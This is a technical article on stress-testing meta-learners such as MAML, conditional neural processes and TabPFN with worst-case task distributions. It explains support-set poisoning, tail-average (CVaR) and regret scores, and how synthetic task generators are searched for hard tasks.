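# Testing meta-learners on worst-case task distributions: how hard tasks are found and what they show about MAML and conditional neural processes

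## Meta-learning and the average-case test

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a model on many small problems so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. An ordinary classifier trained on thousands of pictures of cats and dogs is no help in telling cats from horses. A meta-learner trains on many such sorting problems, each with only a few pictures, which gives it a head start on the next one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey that uses this animal example, lists robotics, healthcare and adaptive control among the applications. In healthcare, data on a single patient or disease is often too sparse to train a model from scratch.

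Researchers usually evaluate a meta-learner by drawing new tasks at random and reporting its average score. In a worst-case test, they instead choose tasks on which the learner does badly.

In a standard toy problem from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), the learner must recover a sine curve, y = a sin(x − b), from a few points on it (for example, five). The amplitude a ranges from 0.1 to 5, and x from −5 to 5. The phase b ranges from 0 to π in the original paper and from 0 to 2π in later papers.

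One such curve is a *task*, whose *task parameters*, a and b, are hidden from the learner. The learner gets a *support set*, the five (x, y) points, and has to predict y at other values of x. Those other points, with their true y values, form the *query set*, and the mean squared error on them is the query loss. Papers on neural processes use "context" and "target" for support and query. "5-shot" means five support examples, or five per class in classification. The *task distribution* determines how often each curve appears.

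*Meta-training* is the long phase before the learner meets any test task. It repeats one cycle: draw a batch of curves from the task distribution, adapt to each support set, measure the loss on each query set, and adjust the shared weights so that the loss after adaptation comes down. In the words of Finn and colleagues, it "treats entire tasks as training examples". In symbols:

minimise over θ: the average over tasks of L(query, support; θ)

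Here θ stands for everything the learner keeps from one task to the next. Meta-learners differ mostly in how they use the support set.

### Two learners, one curve

For example, if the curve has a = 2 and b = 1, the support points at x = −4, −1.5, 0, 2 and 4.5 have heights of about 1.92, −1.20, −1.68, 1.68 and −0.70.

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, learns a set of starting weights θ. Given the five points, it computes the error of the starting network on them and takes one step (or a few) downhill:

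θ′ = θ − γ∇L(support; θ)

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the support error rises fastest, and γ is the step size. The network with weights θ′ then makes the predictions. MAML's objective puts that step inside the loss:

minimise over θ: the average over tasks of L(query; θ − γ∇L(support; θ))

θ only has to be a starting point from which one gradient step leads to a good fit, so it need not fit any curve itself. In Finn and colleagues' sine experiment, the model is a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, or 1,761 weights, and the step size γ is 0.01. The step can change all 1,761 weights in response to the five points. The learner then returns to θ before adapting to the next curve.

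The network's 1,761 weights are too many to follow by hand, so this example uses a learner with two, u and v. It predicts u sin x + v cos x, which can reproduce any curve in the family exactly; the curve above has u = 1.08 and v = −1.68. If phases are uniform over the full circle, every curve has an equally likely mirror image, and the best starting point under MAML's objective is u = v = 0. The initial prediction is therefore a flat line at zero, with a query loss of 1.95 averaged over the whole range of x. One gradient step on the five points with γ = 0.5 gives u = 0.97 and v = −0.71, and the query loss falls to 0.45. The fit is better but still not good, because u is nearly right but v has moved less than half the distance to its correct value.

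If the amplitude doubles and everything else stays the same, the support heights, the step and the remaining error at every x also double. The query loss after adaptation is then four times as large, at 1.80, even though the starting point is the best available on average.

Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, took a different route. A conditional neural process (CNP) has two networks, and neither changes after meta-training. The encoder h turns each support pair into a vector, and the CNP averages those vectors into a single one, z. The decoder takes z together with a query x and returns a prediction. In regression that prediction is a mean and a variance, so it comes with an error bar. The objective is:

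minimise over θ₁ and θ₂: the average over tasks of L(query; z, θ₂), where z = h(support; θ₁)

θ₁ holds the encoder's weights and θ₂ the decoder's. L is usually the negative log-likelihood of the query heights, which punishes a confident error more than a hesitant one. (In the original version the scored points include the support points as well.) The recipe has lasted: *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) defines a CNP in the same way, with the mean as the typical way to combine the vectors.

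For the sine curve, the encoder receives five pairs. In Garnelo and colleagues' regression model, it turns each pair into a vector of 128 numbers. The decoder takes the average of these vectors and predicts a height and a variance at each query x. The model adapts in a single forward pass, with no gradient steps.

A CNP can make the same predictions as the two-weight learner. Suppose its encoder maps each point to (y sin x, y cos x) and its decoder predicts z₁ sin x + z₂ cos x, ignoring the variance. Averaging the encoder's outputs over the five support points gives z = (0.97, −0.71), the same values that the gradient step produced. The match depends on a very simple model and a step size of 0.5. With real networks, MAML and a CNP compute different things from the same five points, and there is no reason to expect them to fail on the same curves.

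*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more recent relative of the CNP, the prior-fitted network, under the name "prior-data fitted network". It is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, that takes an entire dataset plus one unlabelled point and returns a probability distribution over the missing label. All its training tasks are synthetic. A programmed generator, called the prior, produces a dataset, and the training procedure hides some of the labels. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the hidden labels. TabPFN is a prior-fitted network for tabular data. Its tasks are whole synthetic tables, and the generator's settings play the same role as a and b do for sine curves.

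Müller and colleagues prove that lowering this loss brings the predictions closer to the exact Bayesian answer under the chosen prior. But their measure of closeness is also an average over datasets drawn from the prior, so a rare kind of dataset contributes little to it.

### What the mean leaves out

The standard test follows from the training objective. After meta-training, researchers draw new tasks, normally from the same distribution, let the learner adapt to each support set, and report the mean query loss or accuracy. Finn and colleagues report their image-classification results as a mean with a 95% confidence interval over tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that in many papers "performance" means only the total loss on the test tasks, which they consider often insufficient. They mainly propose additional measures, such as adaptation speed and sample efficiency, but these don't measure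 how unevenly the loss is spread across tasks.

An invented example shows why this matters. Learner A has a query loss of 0.2 on 94 of 100 test curves and 5.0 on the other six, for a mean of 0.488. Learner B has a loss of 0.5 on every curve, so A ranks higher in the usual results table. But a flat line at zero would also have a loss of about 5 on a curve of amplitude 3.2, so on those six curves A does about as well as if it had ignored the support set.

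The confidence interval does not show these failures, because it measures only the uncertainty in the mean. With 10,000 test curves in the same proportions, A's result would be 0.488 ± 0.022. A larger test would narrow the interval further, but A would still fail on 6% of the curves.

A does even worse if its failures are concentrated in one region of the task family, such as large amplitudes, and its users work in that region. If such curves make up 30% of the tasks in use, A's mean loss rises to 1.64, more than three times B's. The original 6% resulted from how the examiner sampled the tasks. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, point out that most studies use a uniform or hand-designed distribution over task parameters. A uniform distribution is convenient, but there is seldom evidence that real tasks follow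 it.

The test can miss rarer failures altogether. If the bad region contains one task in a thousand, a random sample of 100 test curves misses it about nine times in ten.

The mean loss is the right thing to minimise when tasks in use follow the test distribution and losses add up. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, warn that training against the single worst task can make a learner highly conservative to guard against a case that almost never occurs. They prefer to average over a worst fraction of tasks (the tail average, or CVaR). A high loss may also reflect the task rather than the learner, since five badly placed points may leave a curve undetermined for any method. The optimality gap accounts for this by subtracting the lowest loss that any method could achieve from the learner's loss. Both objections to worst-case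 testing concern what to measure once hard tasks are found, but the mean alone cannot show whether there are any.

### Hard tasks, perturbed inputs and poisoned support sets

In most of machine learning, an "adversarial" example is an input with a tiny, deliberate change that makes a model go wrong. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, distinguish two places where meta-learners are vulnerable to such changes. An attacker can perturb a query input after the learner has adapted, which is the ordinary kind of attack. The attacker can also poison the learner by perturbing the support set, so that it adapts to corrupted data and all its later predictions on that task become less accurate.

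In the sine curve example, a query attack leaves the five support points unchanged and slightly shifts the x at which the learner has to predict. Poisoning slightly changes the support points. In both cases the task is still 2 sin(x − 1). An adversary that chooses tasks picks a and b without altering any data, so the learner receives five correct points from a curve that it handles badly.

The difference is plain in the formulas. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, defend against query attacks by solving:

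minimise over θ: the average over tasks of [ the maximum over small δ of L(query inputs + δ, support; θ) ]

The maximum is over a bounded change δ to the input, and the average over tasks stays where it was. For worst-case tasks δ disappears and the maximum takes the place of the average:

minimise over θ: the maximum over tasks of L(query, support; θ)

A learner could do very well on Goldblum and colleagues' objective and still fail on a whole group of tasks if the group is small enough. It could also have low loss on every clean task but fail on the same tasks when their inputs are deliberately altered. Wang and colleagues therefore test noise in the support set separately from a shift in the task distribution.

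Hard tasks can also arise without an attacker. They belong to the family of tasks on which the learner trained, so a user can present one by chance. A perturbation has to be engineered, usually with access to a model's gradients, and the result may be specific to that model. Oldewage and colleagues found that their jointly optimised support sets were very damaging to the model they were built on, but transferred to other models no better than an attack that takes less compute.

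Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) introduced TR-MAML in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. The method keeps MAML's gradient step but minimises the maximum loss over the meta-training tasks instead of the average. They argued that a learner trained on the average may do arbitrarily badly on difficult or rare tasks. They knew of no earlier formulation, at least for tasks collected in advance, that minimised the worst task's loss.

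Researchers have since studied the same question in prior-fitted networks. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), an adversary searches for synthetic-data generator settings that produce tables on which TabPFN V2 performs worse than is achievable. In *RAD-TFM*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026) add a constraint that keeps the adversary's tables close to real ones from a given field.

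## Describing a family of tasks so that it can be searched

To search for hard tasks, a tester first has to decide which tasks are allowed and give each one an address. For sine curves this is easy. The allowed tasks form a rectangle, with amplitude along one side and phase along the other, and each point in it is one curve. Wang and colleagues do the same for several other families:

| Family | Task parameters | Range |
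|---|---|---|
| Sine curves | amplitude and phase | 0.1 to 5, and 0 to π (others use 0 to 2π) |
| Pendulum | mass and length | 0.4 to 1.6 for each |
| Acrobot (two linked pendulums) | the two masses | 0.4 to 1.6 for each |
| Point robot | two coordinates of the goal | −0.5 to 0.5 for each |
| Ant (a simulated walking robot) | two coordinates of the goal | −3 to 3 for each |

With a pendulum or an acrobot, the learner sees ten examples of how a push changes the system's motion and has to predict the effect of other pushes. The robots get 20 practice runs and then have to reach a goal whose position they don't know.

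Synthetic tables need more settings, and the generator that Peroni and colleagues use has 16. It is a structural causal model, a chain of causes and effects that produces both the columns of a table and the label to predict. Here it is a small neural network with random weights. The settings include the network's average number of layers (1 to 12), its activation function (four choices), the number of columns (2 to 200) and the share of columns that hold categories instead of numbers (0 to 1).

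Each point in this space defines a distribution of tables, because most of these settings are averages around which the generator draws the actual values, and the network's weights are random too. Peroni and colleagues score a point by averaging the learner's results over 20 of its tables. The search may therefore miss a point where the learner does disastrously on one table in twenty but well on the rest.

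### How the coordinates affect the result

A parameter's range alone can determine which tasks are hard. For example, the two-weight learner from the previous section predicts u sin x + v cos x after one gradient step. With phases from 0 to 2π, its best starting point is a flat line. Its loss on curves of amplitude 5, averaged over random support sets, then hardly depends on phase, at 3.6 for phase 0 and 3.9 for π/2. With phases from 0 to π, the family no longer includes every curve's mirror image, and the best starting point becomes −1.62 cos x. This is closer to some curves than to others, so the loss is 4.0 at phase 0 but only 1.8 at π/2.

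The range of phases may be why two groups disagree about how phase affects difficulty. Collins and colleagues varied phase over the full circle and found that it had little effect. Wang and colleagues used half the circle, and their adversary favoured large amplitudes with phases below 1. The range can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because the two-weight learner does just as badly near π as near 0.

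How the tester spreads tasks over the range matters as well. Suppose one tester draws the amplitude uniformly between 0.1 and 5, and another draws its logarithm uniformly over the same range. On the logarithmic scale, amplitudes from 0.1 to 0.2 get as much weight as those from 2.5 to 5. As before, the two-weight learner's loss is 0.45 at amplitude 2 and grows with the square of the amplitude. If the phase and the support positions stay fixed, the two testers get these results:

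| Loss | Uniform in amplitude | Uniform in log-amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Worst task (amplitude 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Average over the worst 10% of tasks | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Average over the worst half | 1.66 | 0.70 |
| Average over all tasks | 0.96 | 0.36 |

The learner and the set of curves are the same in both columns, so the worst task is also the same. But the two testers use different base distributions, so the lowest amplitude among the worst 10% of tasks is 4.51 for one and 3.38 for the other. A tail average is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states the base distribution.

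Even the worst task found can depend on the coordinates, because a search tries only a limited number of tasks. Twenty random draws have an 88% chance of including an amplitude above 4.5 if they are uniform in amplitude, but a 42% chance if they are uniform in its logarithm. Wang and colleagues also run their experiments with a normal base distribution, where the amplitude has mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.8. Amplitudes above 4.5 then make up about 0.5% of tasks, compared with 10% under the uniform distribution.

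Good coordinates also put similar tasks close together, because many search methods use the loss at one point to estimate the loss nearby. Nugent and Deng (2026) had the same need when they searched for hard inputs to ordinary vision models in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*. Their generators turn a list of 13 to 69 numbers into a picture with its correct label. In one generator, a number sets where a piece of furniture stands on a 16 × 16 grid, and Nugent and Deng ordered the cells so that consecutive numbers refer to adjacent cells. Some jumps remain, because an object whose cell is unavailable goes to the nearest valid one.

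They also kept the number of parameters down by using two numbers to control all the continuous features of an object's shape. This makes the space easier to search but rules out some combinations of features, so the search can't find failures that occur only with those combinations.

### Grouping tasks

So far each task has been a single curve or table. Collins and colleagues define a task more broadly, as a distribution over small learning problems. They divide the amplitude range into 490 slices of width 0.01 and treat each slice, with all its phases, as one task. They do this partly because TR-MAML keeps a weight for every task, which becomes unwieldy when there are very many. Averaging over a slice also reduces the effect of chance in any one support set.

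The drawback of grouping is that averaging can hide failures within a group. If a learner has a loss of 5 on a tenth of the phases in a slice and 0.3 on the rest, the slice averages 0.77 and looks unremarkable. The effect grows with group size. With the two-weight learner and uniform amplitudes, the worst of 490 slices has a loss of 2.81. The worst of five equal slices has a loss of 2.30, and a single slice has a loss of 0.96, which is the ordinary mean.

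Grouping also determines what a good worst-case score guarantees. If a learner has a low loss on its worst group, its average loss will be low however often each group appears, because the average cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. This guarantee does not hold if the mix of tasks within a group changes, for example towards harder phases. That limitation probably mattered little for Collins and colleagues' sine curves, because phase made little difference there.

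Collins and colleagues also use alphabets as groups. Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. Modern methods now tell characters from different alphabets apart too easily, so each problem uses characters from only one alphabet. A task is then the set of all such problems that can be made from one alphabet.

If every possible problem is equally likely under the base distribution, most of them come from large alphabets. An alphabet of 50 characters yields about 40 times as many five-character problems as an alphabet of 25, and nearly 900 million times as many 20-character problems. In the TR-MAML experiments, ordinary MAML sampled alphabets in proportion to these counts, so its training on the harder problems rarely included small alphabets. TR-MAML sampled the alphabets equally.

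### Solvable tasks and fair ranges

If any setting of a task family produces an unsolvable or mislabeled task, a worst-case search will tend to return it as the worst failure. Nugent and Deng therefore require every setting of their generators to produce a picture from which the task can be solved. When the task is to work out the slope of a curved surface, they paint a checkerboard on it so that the warping of the squares shows the slope. They place chairs only where enough of each chair is visible to recognize it. For human figures, they blend poses from motion-capture recordings, because setting each joint freely would produce bodies that pass through themselves.

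Bad settings are harder to rule out in advance for tables. In Peroni and colleagues' generator, the share of missing values can reach 1, so an adversary that maximised only the loss could blank out the whole table. Their adversary therefore maximises the optimality gap, which is about zero when every method fails equally. The reinforcement-learning work that Nugent and Deng review uses a similar measure, called regret, for the same reason.

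Another remedy is to discard bad tasks. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) describe O'PRIOR, a generator of synthetic tables for training prior-fitted networks. It discards a table if too few columns vary, if the support set has almost no examples of some class, or if the quantity to predict barely changes. They keep these checks to a minimum so that the remaining tables do not become unrealistically clean. To avoid making tables too easy by accident, they rescale values and fill in missing ones using statistics from the support rows alone, since the query rows could leak information that a learner would not have in practice.

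A solvable task can still be an unfair test if it lies outside the range used for meta-training. Collins and colleagues meta-trained their learners on amplitudes from 0.1 to 1.05 and from 4.95 to 5, then tested them on the full range, about 80% of which lies in the gap. A high loss at amplitude 3 therefore shows how poorly the learner generalizes to amplitudes it was not trained on. This is useful to know, but it is not evidence that the learner failed to master its training tasks.

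Some tables in O'PRIOR are more debatable. In these, a column tracks the label closely in the support rows but only weakly, or with the sign reversed, in the query rows. A learner cannot detect this change from the support labels. One that has seen many such tables in meta-training might learn to give less weight to a column that fits suspiciously well, but for any other learner the task is close to unfair. Whether to include such tables depends on whether the learner's users have data like this.

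Wang and colleagues advise starting from a broad base distribution and letting the adversary shift weight away from the trivial tasks. This takes more computation and assumes that the range includes the situations that matter. It also makes the conditions above more important, since a wider range can include more impossible or irrelevant tasks.

### Keeping synthetic tables realistic

A synthetic table can be solvable and still look unlike any data that a hospital or an engineering firm would collect. Peroni and colleagues' method, RAD-TFM, therefore fits a *reference distribution* over generator settings to real datasets from one field and requires the adversary to stay near that distribution.

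To make tables of different shapes comparable, Peroni and colleagues first summarise each one in 64 numbers. Of these, 24 describe the table's layout, such as how many columns it has and how many values are missing. Another 24 describe the numerical columns, including how skewed and how correlated they are. The last 16 give a rough idea of how learnable the labels are, for example from the accuracy of a very simple classifier. The three blocks get equal weight, and the distance between two tables is the distance between their summaries.

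The method then searches for settings that generate tables close to the real ones. No single setting covers a whole field, so it looks for several that cover the field together. After each trial, it gives more weight to the real datasets that are still far from any synthetic table, so that later trials focus on them. Finally, it mixes the settings it has tried in the proportions that bring the synthetic tables as a whole closest to the real ones, dropping any settings that don't help. The procedure takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

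The adversary can then shift weight towards hard settings, but only within a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Peroni and colleagues prove that its best choice has the form

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ exp(η δᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of setting i in the reference distribution, δᵢ is the learner's optimality gap there, and qᵢ is the new share. The limit fixes η. Suppose there are only two settings, and the harder one has a reference share of 10%. Peroni and colleagues set the limit at a tenth of the largest possible divergence, which lets that share rise to about 35%. A setting with a reference share of zero stays at zero however badly the learner does on it.

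The fields led to very different tables. In healthcare, the setting with the most weight at the start of training had five two-category columns and a lot of noise. In genomics, it had 200 numerical columns, the most the generator allows, although most of the real datasets had 500. The summaries also leave out the number of rows, which the method holds constant, so the search can't find a failure that appears only in tables with very few or very many rows.

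More seriously, fitting the generator's settings doesn't help if no settings can produce the right kind of table. Peroni and colleagues tried 64 datasets of foreign-exchange prices, where each day depends on the days before, but their generator did not model time. By their measure of coverage, its tables matched none of the real datasets, and training on them did not help TabPFN. Adding a generator with time lags raised coverage from 0 to 5% and TabPFN's score from 0.660 to 0.665 (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The gain in score was small, but coverage was still poor.

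O'PRIOR gives stronger evidence that the kinds of mechanism in a generator matter. Bouadi and colleagues trained the same small network on 40,000 synthetic tables from each generator, changing nothing else. On 21 real datasets, measured on the same scale, the network scored 0.576 with the original TabPFN generator and 0.791 with the best existing generator they tried. It scored 0.834 with a generator that combines several kinds of mechanism within one table, such as neural networks, decision trees and time lags. With the full version of O'PRIOR, which adds messy data, mismatches between support and query rows, and a gradual increase in difficulty, it did slightly worse, at 0.819.

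O'PRIOR's difficulty presets (LOW, MILD and HARD) share the same parameters but allow progressively wider ranges for features such as missing values and hidden confounders. They would suit a stress test because a tester could see how the loss grows from one preset to the next. Realism scores are a weaker guide. The full O'PRIOR resembled all four real tables that Bouadi and colleagues checked more closely overall than the best existing generator did, but the margins were tiny (0.882 against 0.870 on one table). It matched the correlations between columns better but the values within columns worse.

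Peroni and colleagues, by contrast, report that adding tree-based mechanisms made no significant difference. The two findings are compatible, because Peroni and colleagues were improving a TabPFN that had already trained on a huge number of tables, whereas Bouadi and colleagues started from scratch, when a missing mechanism is likely to hurt performance most. In either case, a stress test that searches over the generator's settings can only find failures on the kinds of table the generator can make.

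### Tasks without parameters

Photographs and handwritten characters don't come with parameters such as amplitude and phase. Wang and colleagues say their method may not apply to few-shot classification, because the task parameters can be unavailable. A tester then has a few options, each of which tests something slightly different.

The simplest way to describe a task is by its set of classes. An alphabet of 25 characters gives 53,130 different five-character problems, few enough to check them all. Omniglot as a whole gives about 93 trillion, so the tester has to group the problems, as Collins and colleagues did by alphabet. Alphabets have no natural order, which means a search can't move gradually from one to the next, but the test set has only 20 of them and the tester can easily try every one.

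A learned embedding can supply the missing order. A separate network turns each class into a list of numbers, with similar-looking classes getting similar numbers, and the search moves through the space of these lists. RAD-TFM's 64-number summary is a hand-made version of the same idea. Most points in such a space correspond to no real class, so the search has to be limited to the points that do. If the embedding doesn't capture what makes a class hard, hard classes will be scattered across the space and the search will do little better than picking classes at random.

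The tester can also keep the classes fixed and search over support sets. With 20 drawings of each character, a five-character problem with one example of each has 3.2 million possible support sets. All of them consist of real images with their original labels, so the tester doesn't have to check for generator errors. But this search tests how much the learner depends on good examples, and a learner could pass easily while still confusing two particular characters whatever examples it gets.

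Lastly, a tester can get parameters to search over by replacing the photographs with generated images, as Nugent and Deng do. The labels are then correct by construction, and the tester can generate new images during the search. It is uncertain whether a failure on a generated chair would also occur with a photograph of a real one.

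## Choosing what to measure: worst loss, tail average or gap to the best achievable

A search for hard tasks needs a score to maximise. The tester has to decide how to score each task, for example by its query loss or by how far that loss exceeds the best achievable loss. The tester also has to decide how to combine the scores of many tasks, for example by taking the highest or by averaging the worst tenth.

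### Between the mean and the maximum

Suppose a tester draws ten tasks from the base distribution and gets these query losses, in order of size:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 3.0, 6.0

Suppose a learner's mean loss over ten tasks is 1.3 and its *maximum loss* is 6.0. The maximum would be the same if the learner had a loss of 6.0 on all ten tasks. A chance result on one task can also inflate it. As the tester tries more tasks, the maximum can rise but not fall, so two maxima are comparable only if the searches were equally thorough.

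*Value-at-risk*, or VaR, is a quantile of the losses. At confidence level α, it is the smallest value that at least a share α of the tasks stay within:

VaR = the smallest l for which P(loss ≤ l) ≥ α

At α = 0.8 the VaR is 1.5, because eight of the ten losses are 1.5 or less. It doesn't depend on how far the other two exceed 1.5, so if the worst loss rose from 6 to 60, the VaR would still be 1.5.

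The tail average, or *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), is the mean loss over the worst fraction 1 − α of tasks. At α = 0.8, CVaR averages the worst 20% of tasks, whose losses here are 3.0 and 6.0, giving 4.5. If the worst loss rose to 60, CVaR would be 31.5.

Both names come from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, wanted to choose investments with a low risk of large losses, and they found a convenient way to write the tail average:

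CVaR = the minimum over ξ of { ξ + E[(loss − ξ)⁺] / (1 − α) }

Here (loss − ξ)⁺ is the amount by which a loss exceeds ξ, or zero if it doesn't. With ten tasks and α = 0.8, the second term is half the total excess:

| ξ | Total excess over ξ | ξ + half the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 6.50 |
| 0.8 | 8.1 | 4.85 |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.50 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.50 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.00 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 6.00 |

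The minimum is 4.5, as it should be. Raising ξ slightly adds that amount to the first term and reduces the excess of every task above ξ. This lowers the total as long as more than a fraction 1 − α of the tasks lie above ξ. In the example, the total stops falling at 1.5, which is the VaR, and stays flat up to 3.0 because exactly two tasks lie above ξ in that range. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the VaR is always the left end of this flat stretch, so one minimisation gives both the VaR and the tail average.

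Any other ξ gives too high a result, so an error in the VaR can only make a learner's tail look worse. Wang and colleagues, who use the formula to train MAML on its worst tasks, show that at α = 0.8 the overestimate is less than six times the error in ξ. It is often much smaller. In the example, ξ = 1.0 is off by 0.5 and gives 4.75, an overestimate of 0.25.

For a smooth distribution of losses, the tail average equals the mean of all losses at or above the VaR, but Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, warns that this can fail for a finite list. In the example, three losses are at or above the VaR of 1.5, and their mean is 3.5, while the tail average is 4.5. If 1 − α does not correspond to a whole number of tasks, the task with the lowest loss in the tail counts only in part. At α = 0.75 the tail contains two and a half tasks, so CVaR is (6.0 + 3.0 + 0.5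 × 1.5)/2.5 = 3.9. The minimisation formula handles this automatically.

Moving α from 0 towards 1 takes the tail average from the mean to the maximum:

| α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.50 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 6.00 |

With ten tasks, CVaR equals the maximum loss at α = 0.9, where the tail is a single task. With a continuous family, it only approaches the maximum as α approaches 1, and it excludes tasks with zero probability under the base distribution. A search for the maximum over the whole range of task parameters would include those tasks.

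The meaning of α varies between papers. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), α is the size of the tail, so "CVaR at 0.1" is the mean of the worst tenth, or 6.0 for the ten tasks. Under the convention used here, "CVaR at 0.1" is the mean of the worst nine tenths, or 1.43.

### What a tail average guarantees

The tail average is also the highest mean loss an adversary can produce by changing how often each task appears, if it can multiply a task's probability by at most 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.8 the limit is a factor of five, so each of the ten tasks can go from a probability of 0.1 to at most 0.5. The adversary does best by giving 0.5 to each of the two worst tasks, for a mean loss of 4.5. At α = 0.75 the limit is a factor of four, so it gives 0.4 to each of the two worst tasks and the remaining 0.2 to the third worst, for a mean loss of 3.9.

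Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, give a short proof. Let Q be the factor by which the adversary multiplies each task's probability. Q lies between 0 and 1/(1 − α), and its average is 1 because the new probabilities must still add up to 1. Then for any ξ:

E[Q × loss] = ξ + E[Q × (loss − ξ)] ≤ ξ + E[(loss − ξ)⁺] / (1 − α)

The equality holds because Q averages 1. The inequality holds because the right-hand side drops the negative terms and raises Q to its limit on the rest. The adversary's mean therefore cannot exceed Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression for any ξ, including the one that minimises it. The adversary reaches that minimum by using the full factor on every task with a loss above the VaR and zero on every task with a loss below it. Tasks with losses exactly at the VaR get the remaining probability.

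*Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) gives the same rule for a finite list of scenarios, but uses payoffs instead of losses, so the adversary looks for the lowest mean. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to meta-learning. The adversary selects a group of tasks with total probability 1 − α, and the learner then trains on that group.

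This makes a tail average useful to someone who expects the mix of tasks to change. Learner A from the first section had a loss of 5.0 on 6% of curves and 0.2 on the rest. Its CVaR at α = 0.8 is (0.06 × 5.0 + 0.14 × 0.2)/0.2 = 1.64. This equals its mean loss when the bad curves made up 30% of the tasks in use, because averaging over only the worst fifth of curves gives each of them five times its original weight, which raises the bad curves' share from 6% to 30%. Learner B, with a loss of 0.5 on every curve, has a CVaR of 0.5 at every α.

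It also suggests how to choose α. If no kind of task is likely to be more than k times as common in use as in the test, the tail average at α = 1 − 1/k is an upper limit on the mean loss in use. This limit does not cover tasks that never occur in the base distribution. A high α also needs a large sample, since at α = 0.99 a test with 100 tasks has only one task in its tail.

### When every method would fail

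All the scores so far count a loss of 6.0 against the learner, even on a task where any method would do badly. The optimality gap corrects for this by comparing the loss with the best achievable, and it can change which model looks best.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example from ordinary machine learning. One source always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict the same number for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error. Its *regret* on a source is its loss minus the lower of the losses that 0.3 and 0.6 would give on that source.

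| Prediction | Loss, constant source | Loss, random source | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Predicting 0.6 gives a lower worst loss than predicting 0.3, even though 0.6 is far from the constant source's 0.1. Of the 0.26 loss that 0.6 incurs on the random source, 0.25 is noise that no prediction could remove. Regret subtracts this noise, and 0.3 has the lower worst-case regret.

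With squared error, the expected loss is the noise variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true function. Subtracting the best model's loss to get the regret cancels the variance. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) notes that minimising the worst regret therefore means minimising the worst distance from the true function, apart from any distance that remains even with the best available model.

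Regret can also mislead. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two tasks and another has losses of, say, 0.51 and 0.4. The second model looks clearly better, but its worst regret is slightly higher (0.51 against 0.50) because a third model has a loss of zero on the first task, despite a loss of 1 on the second. Regret penalises the second model for not matching a specialist on the first task. The same can happen to a meta-learner, which has to handle the whole family of tasks, whenever the tester compares it with the best model for each task.

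### The gap for cross-entropy

The negative log-probability loss of prior-fitted networks is known in classification as cross-entropy. Suppose the true probability of label y is p(y) and the model predicts g(y). The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) log g(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/g(y)]

The first term on the right depends only on the data. Averaged over the rows of a table, it is the *conditional entropy*, the uncertainty left about the label once the features are known. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the truth, which is never negative and is zero only if g = p. The conditional entropy is therefore the lowest achievable loss, and the divergence is the optimality gap.

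The ranking of tasks can change completely when the tester subtracts the entropy:

| Task | Prediction | Loss | Lowest achievable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label is a fair coin flip | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Label is "yes" 70% of the time | 90% "yes" | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| Label is always "yes" | 60% "yes" | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

The last task has the lowest loss and the largest gap. It is also the only one of the three on which a good learner could do much better.

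*Robust Tabular Foundation Models* defines the gap using the entropy of a known generator, but a few-shot learner sees only the support set, so part of the gap comes from having few examples. Suppose a coin lands on one particular side 90% of the time and the learner doesn't know which side. Someone who knows which side can achieve an expected loss of 0.325. With no support examples, no learner can do better than 0.693, and after one flip the best possible is 0.471. The part of the gap due to having few examples should be small for a table with hundreds of informative rows, but it can be large with five examples.

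### Estimating the gap with baseline models

The conditional entropy of a synthetic table is usually too hard to calculate. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* and its successor RAD-TFM instead fit several standard models to each table, including three based on decision trees (random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost), and subtract the lowest of these models' losses from the learner's loss.

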